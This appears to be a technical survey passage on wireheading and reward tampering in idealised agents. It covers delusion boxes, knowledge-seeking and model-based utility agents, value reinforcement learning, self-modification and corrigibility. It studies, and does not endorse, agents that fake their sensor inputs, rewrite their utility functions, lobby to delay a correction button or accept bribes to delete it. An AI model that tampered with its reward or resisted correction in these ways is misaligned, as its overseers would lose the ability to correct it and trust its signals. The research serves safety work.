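The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It has a test, g(o₁, …, o|h|), that its observations either pass or fail, and it can pass only once. Utility halves with each step of delay, so the agent is in a hurry. Suppose that the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test has n steps, and that the agent would need l steps to pass it honestly. The box can supply the short sequence directly, so using it is worth at least p × 2⁻ⁿ, while honest work is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent uses the box at the latest when

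p > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ.

For example, a robot's goal might be to see three consecutive images of a clean kitchen, and cleaning the kitchen and looking at it would take ten steps. With n = 3 and l = 10, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1%. The longer the cleaning takes, the less evidence the agent needs before it uses the delusion box instead.

This result is built into the definition. Most people would take the robot's goal to be a clean kitchen, but this agent's goal is a sequence of images. If the box shows it three clean kitchens, it has done exactly what its utility function specifies, and only its designers have reason to call it deluded. Ring and Orseau's argument therefore does not cover an agent whose goal concerns the kitchen itself. It does show that removing the reward signal is not enough, because a test applied to observations is just as easy to satisfy falsely.

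An agent can calculate utility only from its observations and internal state, but it could use its observations to estimate the state of the kitchen and then value the estimated state. If it understood that blinding its camera leaves the floor dirty, it would expect no gain from doing so. Utilities defined on a model of the world are based on this idea.

The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly as often as possible, so it always predicts the one it believes is most probable. Accurate prediction usually requires learning about the world. But an agent with a delusion box programs the box to output the same observation at every step, which makes all its later predictions correct.

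Ring and Orseau support this with a count of errors. A predictor of this kind makes roughly −log ρ(q) mistakes while learning an environment q, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, learning it in full could take about a thousand mistakes. But the agent only has to learn that it is in one of the many environments with a delusion box, which together have more weight than any one of them. If their combined weight were 2⁻²⁰, about twenty mistakes would be enough. After that, genuine observations could only cause errors, so the agent blocks them.

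Unlike the reward maximiser, this agent has to blind itself, and the goal-seeking agent must also replace what it would have seen. Ring and Orseau think both therefore resemble human drug users more closely than the reward maximiser does.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history h. A surprising observation reduces ρ(h) more than an expected one, so this agent seeks the observations that the prediction-seeker avoids.

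Suppose there are eight equally probable worlds, four of which contain a delusion box, and the agent is in one of those four. It programs the box to show a blank screen. The screen goes blank, which rules out the four worlds without a box, and ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2. A second blank screen rules out no more worlds, because all four remaining worlds would produce it. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, two informative observations could identify the true world and lower ρ(h) to 1/8.

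Ring and Orseau's argument has the same form. The agent's own program can't reduce ρ(h) below the combined weight of all the environments with a box. Only observations from the inner environment can do that, and the box blocks them. They conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", and the example shows why they include "consistently". Trying the box once can be informative, and an agent could also use the box to recode its observations reversibly, for example by swapping black and white, without losing information.

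The conclusion strictly applies only to a version of the agent that knows the true environment when it plans but still uses the original beliefs ρ to measure how much a history rules out. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't prove it.

This result also complicates the objection to the goal-seeking agent, because the knowledge-seeker's utility depends on its observations too, yet the box is of little use to it. The box is attractive when an agent can write down, in advance, a sequence of observations that will score highly. A reward maximiser, a goal-seeker and a predictor can all do this, but a knowledge-seeker can't, because it learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself. Orseau gave much the same explanation in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that the agent already knows whatever it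 would put into its environment, so it can fake rewards but not knowledge. He thought, though he wasn't completely sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

He also warned against treating knowledge-seeking as learning to predict every possible future. An agent with that aim might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to this move, since the trap offers nothing further to learn.

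### Noise and information

Orseau (2011) developed the knowledge-seeking agent further in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, as a model of intelligence "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction is AIXI's method of prediction and does not involve choosing actions. He proved that, for a class of horizon functions, the agent's performance approaches the best possible as it learns.

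This early version only works properly in deterministic environments, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. There, every surprise rules out the candidate environments that predicted something else. In a stochastic environment, where chance plays a part, an agent can be surprised without learning anything. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could consider this a form of self-delusion.

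One can see the problem by comparing two ways of scoring an observation. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the uncertainty of the observations it is about to receive:

entropy-seeking value = E[−log₂ ρ(future observations | h)].

An information-seeking agent maximises the expected fall in its uncertainty about which environment it is in:

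information-seeking value = E[entropy of beliefs before − entropy of beliefs after].

Suppose an agent can open an envelope containing a card that is equally likely to be red or black, or watch a screen that shows a random black or white dot at every step. Opening the envelope is worth 1 bit to both the entropy-seeker and the information-seeker the first time, and nothing after that. Watching the screen is worth 1 bit per step to the entropy-seeker, so ten steps are worth 10 bits. It is worth nothing to the information-seeker, because every environment that agent considers possible gives the next dot a 50% chance of being white, so seeing the dot doesn't change its beliefs.

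*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version and showed that it does not treat noise as information and avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an equivalent form of its value. This is the average, weighted by the agent's beliefs, of how far each possible environment's predictions differ from the agent's overall prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If all the environments predict the same random dots, every difference is zero. The two versions of the agent coincide in deterministic environments, which explains why the flaw did not appear there.

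The AIXIjs simulator, which Majha and colleagues used for their wireheading tests, includes a demonstration in which one tile in a small grid produces random observations and no reward. The entropy-seeking agents fixate on the noise and fail to explore, while the information-seeking agent ignores the tile and explores the rest of the grid.

An agent that seeks entropy can choose badly even without a noisy screen. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two equally probable environments and two actions, α and β. Action α returns 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, which would tell the agent which environment it is in, but there is a 90% chance that the environment ends before returning anything. Action β returns 0 in both environments, with a 50% chance that the environment ends first. If the agent scores only the observations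 and ignores the possible endings, α is worth about 0.43 bits and β is worth 0.5, so it picks β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Rescaling the probabilities of the observations so that they add up to 1 fixes this, because α is then worth 1 bit and β is worth 0.

An agent that seeks information also learns a better model of the world than one that seeks reward. AIXI learns to estimate the value of its own behaviour, but may never discover what would have happened if it had acted differently. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* cites a theorem that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take.

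### The cost of seeking only knowledge

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. This is a low standard for success, since the agent doesn't corrupt its reward only because it has none, and without a reward its designers have no way to ask it for anything. Orseau presents the agent as completely autonomous, with no need for a teacher, but a robot that is supposed to clean a kitchen has to be taught what its owner wants.

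A knowledge-seeking robot would mop the floor only if it expected to learn from mopping, and it might learn more by taking the sink apart. It would avoid a trap that cut off its information, but nothing in its utility function would stop it from running an informative experiment that harmed people.

Designers could try to combine curiosity with a task. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes BayesExp, an agent defined by Tor Lattimore. Whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp explores for a while to gain information. Otherwise it takes one step to maximise reward. The threshold gradually falls towards zero. The added exploration corrects AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early, and under suitable discounting the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero in every computable environment.

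An environment with a delusion box is one of those environments, and the best possible reward there is 1 at every step. If the reward for honest work always stays below some fixed number less than 1, BayesExp can approach that optimum only by using the box most of the time. Its exploration makes it more likely to discover what the box can do, and it then has a reason to use the box during its reward-seeking steps.

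## Utility defined on the world instead of the signal

Suppose a jeweller buys an agent to keep her diamonds in a vault, and a camera inside the vault sends the agent a picture at every step. If the agent's utility depends on the camera showing diamonds, it can guard the vault or tape a photograph of diamonds over the lens, and the photograph will keep its utility high even after a burglary. If its utility depends on diamonds being in the vault, it has no reason to use the photograph, which protects nothing and would make a burglary harder to notice.

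The picture is a signal, and the diamonds are its referent, or what it represents. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, objects to reinforcement learning because a reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the world. He would prefer to put those changes directly into the agent's utility function. But the agent would still have to calculate that utility from its history of actions and observations.

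### Scoring whole histories

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent he called an observation-utility maximiser. It differs from a reward maximiser in what it adds up over the possible histories:

reward maximiser: value of an action = Σ P(history | action) × (r₁ + … + rₘ)

observation-utility maximiser: value of an action = Σ P(history | action) × U(history)

The rewards in the first line come from outside the agent, so the agent may gain by influencing whoever produces them. In the second line, the agent applies its own function U to everything it expects to do and observe. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a post by Abram Demski, describes this as assessing plans with the current utility function instead of predicting what that function will output later. Demski calls the incentive to hack the source of reward the "easy problem of wireheading".

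Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had no reward signal either, but it still used the delusion box because the test for reaching its goal used only observations. Dewey's utility function U can also depend on actions, so a designer could penalise the agent for taping something over the lens.

The definition doesn't require this, however, and by itself it rules out no behaviour. For any agent, U can be defined as 1 if every action in the history is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this U behaves exactly like the original. Whether an observation-utility maximiser tampers therefore depends on which U its designers choose.

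Everitt and colleagues call such a function a history-based reward function. They show that one exists that avoids input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The full history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can give reward only while it has. In their grid world with the fake diamonds, it would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. They acknowledge that this has little practical use, since anyone who knew the policy could usually program it directly. The jeweller needs a function that identifies whether her diamonds are safe and leaves the agent to work out how to protect them.

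Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also define utility on histories in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function and prove that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make little difference to the utility. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, with no discounting. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

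Wyeth and Hutter's extension also requires a choice about histories that end, because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations. A designer can treat this as a chance that the agent dies, and must then decide what the shortened history is worth, or the agent can treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst possible continuation. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before it pays. The first step counts for a half, the second for a quarter and so on. If the end is death and the missing steps count as 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the agent instead fills the missing steps with the lowest reward, which is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter leave open which reading is right. Their results also apply to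 a utility function that counts diamonds on camera, so they don't solve the jeweller's problem.

### Computing utility on a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent infer a model of its environment from its history, then compute utility from the states of that model rather than directly from the history. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief.

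In his formal version, the agent picks the program q that best explains its history h, with a penalty for length:

q = the program that maximises P(h | q) × 2^−|q|

The program has internal states that the agent doesn't observe directly. If z is a possible sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over z.

For the vault, z might include the number of diamonds at each step. The history records that the agent taped up a photograph, so under an accurate model the photograph is not evidence of diamonds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later statement of the proposal, explains that utility must depend on the entire history because the model does.

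Hibbard works through two small examples whose variables are all true or false. One can be pictured as a vault with a left and a right compartment and a single diamond. Every four steps the diamond lands in a random compartment, and it stays there for the next three. At each step the agent guards one compartment and earns 1 if the diamond is there at the next step. A camera shows the correct compartment unless the agent switches on an override, a simple delusion box that makes the camera show whatever the agent chooses.

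The agent learns how this setup works during a training period. Suppose the camera shows the diamond on the left. The agent overrides it to show the right for a step or two, then switches the override off, and the camera shows the left again. Something other than the camera must have stored the diamond's position, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for it. The designers could not refer to this variable directly when they wrote the utility function, because the model did not exist yet. They used a description instead, "the environment variable that is observed", which the position variable now matches.

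The agent then uses its model to plan. With the override off, it knows where the diamond will be on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing right on the fourth, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the override on, it loses track of the diamond and averages 0.5, so it leaves the override off. An agent that earned reward whenever the camera agreed with its guess would leave the override on and score 1 every time.

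Hibbard compares leaving the override off with keeping it on permanently. But the agent only needs to look once every four steps to earn 0.875, so it could use the override on the other three without earning less. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. A model-based utility function removes the benefit of self-deception, but it gives the agent a reason to keep the camera clear only while the agent can still learn from what it sees.

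In the other example, the agent never observes the variable that matters and has to infer it from two that it does observe. It still does not override them. The jeweller's agent could likewise value diamonds in a closed box that no camera can see into.

Hibbard says he has given examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a short proof, but it also requires the utility function to ignore the part of the state that corrupts the signal. This condition is needed because the state of the world includes the photograph on the lens. "The number of diamonds the camera shows" is therefore also a function of the state, and an agent with that utility function would tape up the photograph.

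### Reward as evidence of what the owner wants

The jeweller may not be able to write down a utility function over vaults, particularly if the agent's model is a neural network she can't interpret. Dewey's second proposal, the value learner, starts with a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the distribution it would hold in that future. This gives it a reason to bring about futures in which the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

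Everitt and Hutter try to remove that reason with what they call value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats the reward as evidence about the true utility function. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. The jeweller judges the state and issues a reward, but the agent may have corrupted the signal, so the reward r it observes can differ from the one she issued.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts what will happen, including the observed reward B(r | s) with any corruption. C assigns a probability to each candidate utility function u, which also gives the probability C(r | s) of each reward if the signal is honest. The value of an action is

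V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over s, r and u.

This formula alone doesn't help. Once the agent has observed r, only utility functions with u(s) = r remain possible, so the expected utility is always r and the agent is a reward maximiser again.

Their chess example of the problem also works for the vault. Suppose there is a 2/3 probability that the jeweller wants her diamonds kept, in which case emptying the vault scores −1, and a 1/3 probability that she wants the vault emptied, in which case emptying it scores 1. Leaving everything in place scores 0 either way. An unrestricted agent empties the vault and rigs the signal to read 1. Only a jeweller who wanted the vault emptied would have given that reward, so the agent becomes certain that she wanted it emptied and calculates its utility as 1.

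Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's choices. It may take an action only if, for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The rigged signal fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 when an honest signal would give 1 with a probability of only 1/3. If the signal is honest, emptying the vault is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent leaves the diamonds alone. Their theorem says that for every permitted action the value reduces to

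V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u.

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective. The agent still learns from the reward it actually gets, but it can't gain by choosing an action that it expects will push its beliefs in a particular direction.

Designers who use this test don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or check the agent's internal state for sensor tampering, but they must make B and C agree wherever the signal is honest, and at least one action must pass the test. To show that the agent learns the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the signal stays honest unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. They need this assumption because an action that corrupts the signal can still pass the test. If the jeweller's two possible wishes were equally probable, a device that swapped −1 and 1 would leave the predicted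 rewards unchanged, and the agent would learn the opposite of what she wanted. The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to install the device.

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy program with 20 states, seven levels of reward and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged signal that read 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate signal. The agent worked out C from B using two well-chosen states whose signals the experimenters knew to be accurate. This was possible partly because the list of candidates was short and complete. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when no C matches B exactly, and whether the result holds for a sequence of actions.

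### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues later developed Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. An agent that plans ahead often compresses its history into a belief state, a summary that its model uses to predict future observations. The designers feed this belief state to the reward function instead of the camera image. The photograph changes the image, but an agent that remembers taping it up won't believe the diamonds are there.

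The agent might then try to edit the belief, a possibility that Majha and colleagues had raised. In Everitt and colleagues' design, the agent evaluates every plan with its current predictive model. Suppose it considers rewriting that model so that it will always believe the vault is full. The current model still predicts an empty vault, so the agent assigns the plan no utility. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A display that showed the agent's beliefs to the vault's guards would break this assumption.

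Retraining the predictive model can also break a reward function that depends on the model's belief state. Suppose the belief state consists of two numbers, and the reward function treats the first as the probability that the diamonds are in the vault. The old model represents 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1), but the retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then treat a full vault as empty and encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes this into account may try to preserve its old model or have the reward function updated to match the new one. The designers can instead remove the agent's incentive to interfere with retraining by building it to plan as if its model will never change, although someone still has to correct the reward function.

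Even without retraining, the reward function must interpret belief states accurately, or the agent can earn reward by entering a belief state that the function interprets wrongly. The belief state must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict camera images encourages it to track the diamonds only if some future image might reveal them. In the grid world, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so the real positions matter for prediction. If the photograph stays on the lens forever and nobody opens the vault, a model could predict every image perfectly without representing the diamonds.

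### Finding the diamond in the model

In Hibbard's example, exactly one variable matched the designers' description. A model of a real vault might have separate variables for the diamonds, the bright patch in the image and the photograph on the lens. Hibbard accepts that a description might match several variables in his first example. He also accepts that a description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He suggests that designers could describe what they value with text, images or sounds. An image would be a poor choice here because the photograph would match it as well as the diamonds do.

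*The Pointers Problem* generalises this difficulty. A person's utility depends on latent variables, the unobserved things in her model of the world that explain what she observes. An agent meant to serve her has to find the corresponding variables in its own model, which may divide the world differently. The post argues that the conceptual difficulty lies in matching these variables (the "pointers"), not in the values. It is easy to say that the jeweller prefers more diamonds to fewer, but much harder to specify what counts as a diamond in the agent's model.

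A correct pointer can also break when the agent learns more. De Blanc calls the model in which an agent describes its world an ontology, and the agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the ontology in which its designers defined its goal. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. Defining utility on the agent's observations instead of the world has the advantage of avoiding this crisis, because the observations keep the same form whatever the agent believes about physics.

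De Blanc's solution is to translate the utility function. He looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map in the other direction. He chooses the two maps so that each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as well as possible. A new state s then has the utility

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′), summed over the old states s′.

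De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, each end mapped to the same end of the old corridor, and the middle position was split almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

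The method might still give the wrong answer for the vault. Suppose the old model had only one state in which the camera showed diamonds, and the agent later learned about photographs. Its new model has two such states, one with real diamonds and one with a photograph. Both produce the same image, so the map may well send both to the same old state and give them the same utility. A better map couldn't fix this, because the old utility function never distinguished between them.

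*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. An agent that is unsure what counts as a diamond may therefore have good reason to find out before acting, but it still needs evidence that could settle the question.

A jeweller's ratings may not teach an agent to value diamonds in the vault rather than diamonds on camera. If she rates its work on a thousand days, and the camera shows diamonds exactly when the vault contains them, both hypotheses about what she is rating predict the same ratings. The ratings therefore don't change the agent's prior odds between the two. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may not help, because the agent receives the camera image directly but has to infer the diamonds.

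Data from days when the agent tampered could make this worse. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function equal to the observed reward fits every reward the agent receives, corrupted or not. They suggest that such functions may have too little prior weight to cause trouble, but they don't prove it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a similar problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour. The method represents what she values but not why. If the jeweller checks the camera every night, she could want the picture for its own sake or as evidence about her diamonds.

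To tell the two hypotheses apart, the agent needs examples in which the camera shows diamonds, the vault is empty and the rating is correct, and someone has to open the vault to provide them. Those examples would rule out "diamonds on camera", but they would also fit "the person who opens the vault reports diamonds". The agent could falsify that report too.

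## Judging future outcomes by the current reward function

Even if the jeweller's agent has a utility function that refers to the real diamonds, it might be able to edit its own program and replace that function with one that returns the highest possible value whatever happens to the vault. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it evaluates the change before making it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent set its own utility function to 1 for every position by typing a certain command. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. They assume the agent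 can make any change to itself at any time, which overstates what a real agent could do. They chose this assumption so that a proof that the agent does not modify itself would also cover less capable agents.

### Three ways to value a change

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward function gives a reward of 1 per step for cleaning and 0 for idleness. The robot can replace it with a function that gives 10 per step for idleness and 0 for cleaning, after which it would stop cleaning. Switching would earn 10 per step under the new function but 0 under the current one, because the robot would be idle. Continuing to clean would earn 1 per step under the current function.

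Everitt, Filan and colleagues define three agents that make this comparison differently. Let uₜ be the utility function the agent has now, uₜ₊₁ the one it will have after its action, and γ the discount factor. The value of an action is the expected value of

hedonistic agent: uₜ₊₁(history) + γ × (value of continuing with the current policy)

ignorant agent: uₜ(history) + γ × (value of continuing with the current policy)

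realistic agent: uₜ(history) + γ × (value of continuing with the next policy)

The ignorant and realistic agents apply uₜ to every later step as well. The hedonistic agent applies whichever function it will have by then.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow after switching | Switching, per step | Not switching, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Idleness | 10 | 1 |
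| Ignorant | The current one | Cleaning, as before | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic | The current one | Idleness | 0 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot switches utility functions. In the formal model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the hedonistic agent does best by installing a function that always returns 1. Everitt, Filan and colleagues think ordinary reinforcement learning creates this incentive. They write that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, though it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

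The ignorant robot judges outcomes by its current reward function but doesn't predict that switching functions would change its behaviour. It therefore values switching and not switching equally, and could choose either. The danger is that it could damage itself by accident, as when a planetary rover drives into a rock that breaks its computer.

The realistic robot keeps its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, and neither its utility nor its predictions about the world depend on how it has modified itself, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function.

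The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the bad response makes the expected value of adopting the new policy strictly lower than that of keeping the original. An optimal agent would therefore keep the original policy.

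The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, for example by making its program faster. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty would also discourage useful changes. The new policy may even contain bad instructions for situations that the agent's behaviour will never produce. The theorem is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result that some optimal policy never modifies itself, because it covers every optimal policy. Hibbard's result is also true of the ignorant agent.

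The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it doesn't cover changes to the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent would not rewrite its utility function, but it might rewrite the chess program to make it report wins.

### Scoring every future with one function

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, described in a 2003 preprint, already used the same idea. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent changing its reward function. He used current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent evaluates simulated futures with its current reward function.

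Let Sₜ be the state at step t and Θₜ the reward function the agent has then. At step k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

An agent that uses its current reward function maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Later reward functions don't appear in the second sum, so the agent can't raise the sum just by making them return higher rewards. It can't change Θₖ either, because Θₖ was already in place when the agent chose its action.

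However, later reward functions still affect what happens, because at step k + 1 the agent will plan with Θₖ₊₁. If this differs from Θₖ, the agent may abandon its earlier plan. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks, an agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If the user then corrected the function, the agent would push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. An agent can either plan for this time-inconsistency or ignore it.

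### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

An agent that plans for time-inconsistency treats its later self almost as another agent. It works out what it would do at the last decision under each possible reward function, then repeats the calculation for each earlier step until it reaches the present. It finds that a later self with a different reward function would work against its present aims, so it tries to keep the function as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would generally protect their goals for this reason.

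In the grid world, this agent avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and collects rocks. If it visited the user, its later self would collect diamonds, and the agent counts that change as a loss under its current reward function. It has no reason to make diamonds valuable by stepping on their parameter tile, because it would still judge them by the old value. Avoiding the user's correction is still a form of tampering.

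Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already pointed out this flaw in the realistic agent. If designers give it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If it is supposed to learn its utility function gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this resistance in a car factory. Corrigibility means an agent doesn't resist authorised people's attempts to change its goals. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby. A petrol car scores 2 until people press a button, after which it scores −2. An electric car always scores 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after six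 steps. In the simulations, any agent with lobbying power used it to delay the button press.

An agent ignores time-inconsistency when it plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues take this idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. Such an agent doesn't predict its future reward functions and has no reason to preserve or change them. In the grid world, it takes the shortest route to the rocks, which passes through the user tile. The user corrects the reward parameters there, and the agent then collects diamonds as intended.

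The good result depends partly on where the user is. This agent accepts correction but has no reason to seek it, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep collecting rocks until the user came to it.

This is the ignorant agent from the 2016 paper. There, its indifference was a defect because it might damage itself, but here the same indifference lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it.

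Holtman instead keeps the agent's foresight and compensates it for being corrected. When people press the button, a correction term adds the future reward the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the reward it now expects. The agent gains nothing by hastening or delaying the press, and in the simulations it stops lobbying. However, it plans as if nobody would ever press the button, which leads to strange investments. In one run, it interrupted production to improve the petrol assembly line just before the press, so it never used the improvement.

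### When the assumptions fail

Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions about the reward function. It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is uninformative, so the agent can't learn from it how the world will behave. It is state-based, so the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has when it reaches that state. If all three hold, an agent that plans for time-inconsistency has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no reason to influence it at all, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions.

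If others can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. This can be a good plan even when judged by the current function, if the agent gains more from the cooperation than it loses from the change.

Holtman simulated a similar case with a character he calls the Bribal Cat. The Cat offers the factory agent extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying to delay the button. Six extra cars outweigh the loss under the reward function the agent had when it accepted, so accepting wasn't a mistake. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because the cars appear only if the agent modifies itself. An agent that ignored time-inconsistency should be even easier to bribe, because it would expect to behave as before after the deletion, so even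 one extra car would be a gain.

Without a bribe, the corrected factory agent protects its reward function only from changes that would affect its behaviour. Holtman let it change the score an electric car earns before the button press from 1 to another value. It was indifferent to 0.5 and 1.5, since petrol cars still scored more, but it refused any value of 2 or above. Holtman also describes a case where the agent cannot protect its reward function, because an Unstoppable Weasel chews through its wiring and scrambles the function whatever the agent does.

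If the reward function carries information about the world, an agent that plans for time-inconsistency may tamper with the function to see how the user reacts. Suppose the user always checks the robot's settings before guests arrive. The robot could change a setting, and if the user fixed it, the robot would learn that guests are coming. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency avoids this problem if it also assumes that it won't observe its later reward functions.

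Everitt and colleagues give no example of a reward function that isn't state-based, but another of Holtman's simulations contains one. To make the factory agent harder to bribe, he subtracted 10,000 points from its reward whenever its reward function changed. At 2 points per petrol car, this penalty cancels out the reward from 5,000 cars. With the penalty in place, the agent refused a bribe of 5,004 cars and accepted one of 5,006.

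The agent now values its reward function for its own sake as well as for the cars it leads to. Holtman warns that if the penalty were too large, the agent would divert resources to protecting the function from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. Someone who threatened to alter its reward function unless it handed over two cars would get them, even if the threat was not very credible.

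### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

Designers may get one of these two kinds of agent without choosing it, because common learning algorithms already differ in this respect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when something changes the action an agent selects, such as a supervisor overriding the agent or damage stopping it from moving as it intended.

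Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action)

Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next, even if a supervisor always prevents it, so the agent learns to act as if nobody will interfere. Sarsa's target is ambiguous when something changes the agent's action. The "virtual" version uses the action the agent's policy would have chosen, so it also ignores interference. The "empirical" version uses the action actually taken, so it learns to avoid states in which interference lowers its reward. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get more reward, so they adapt to interference in any way that increases reward.

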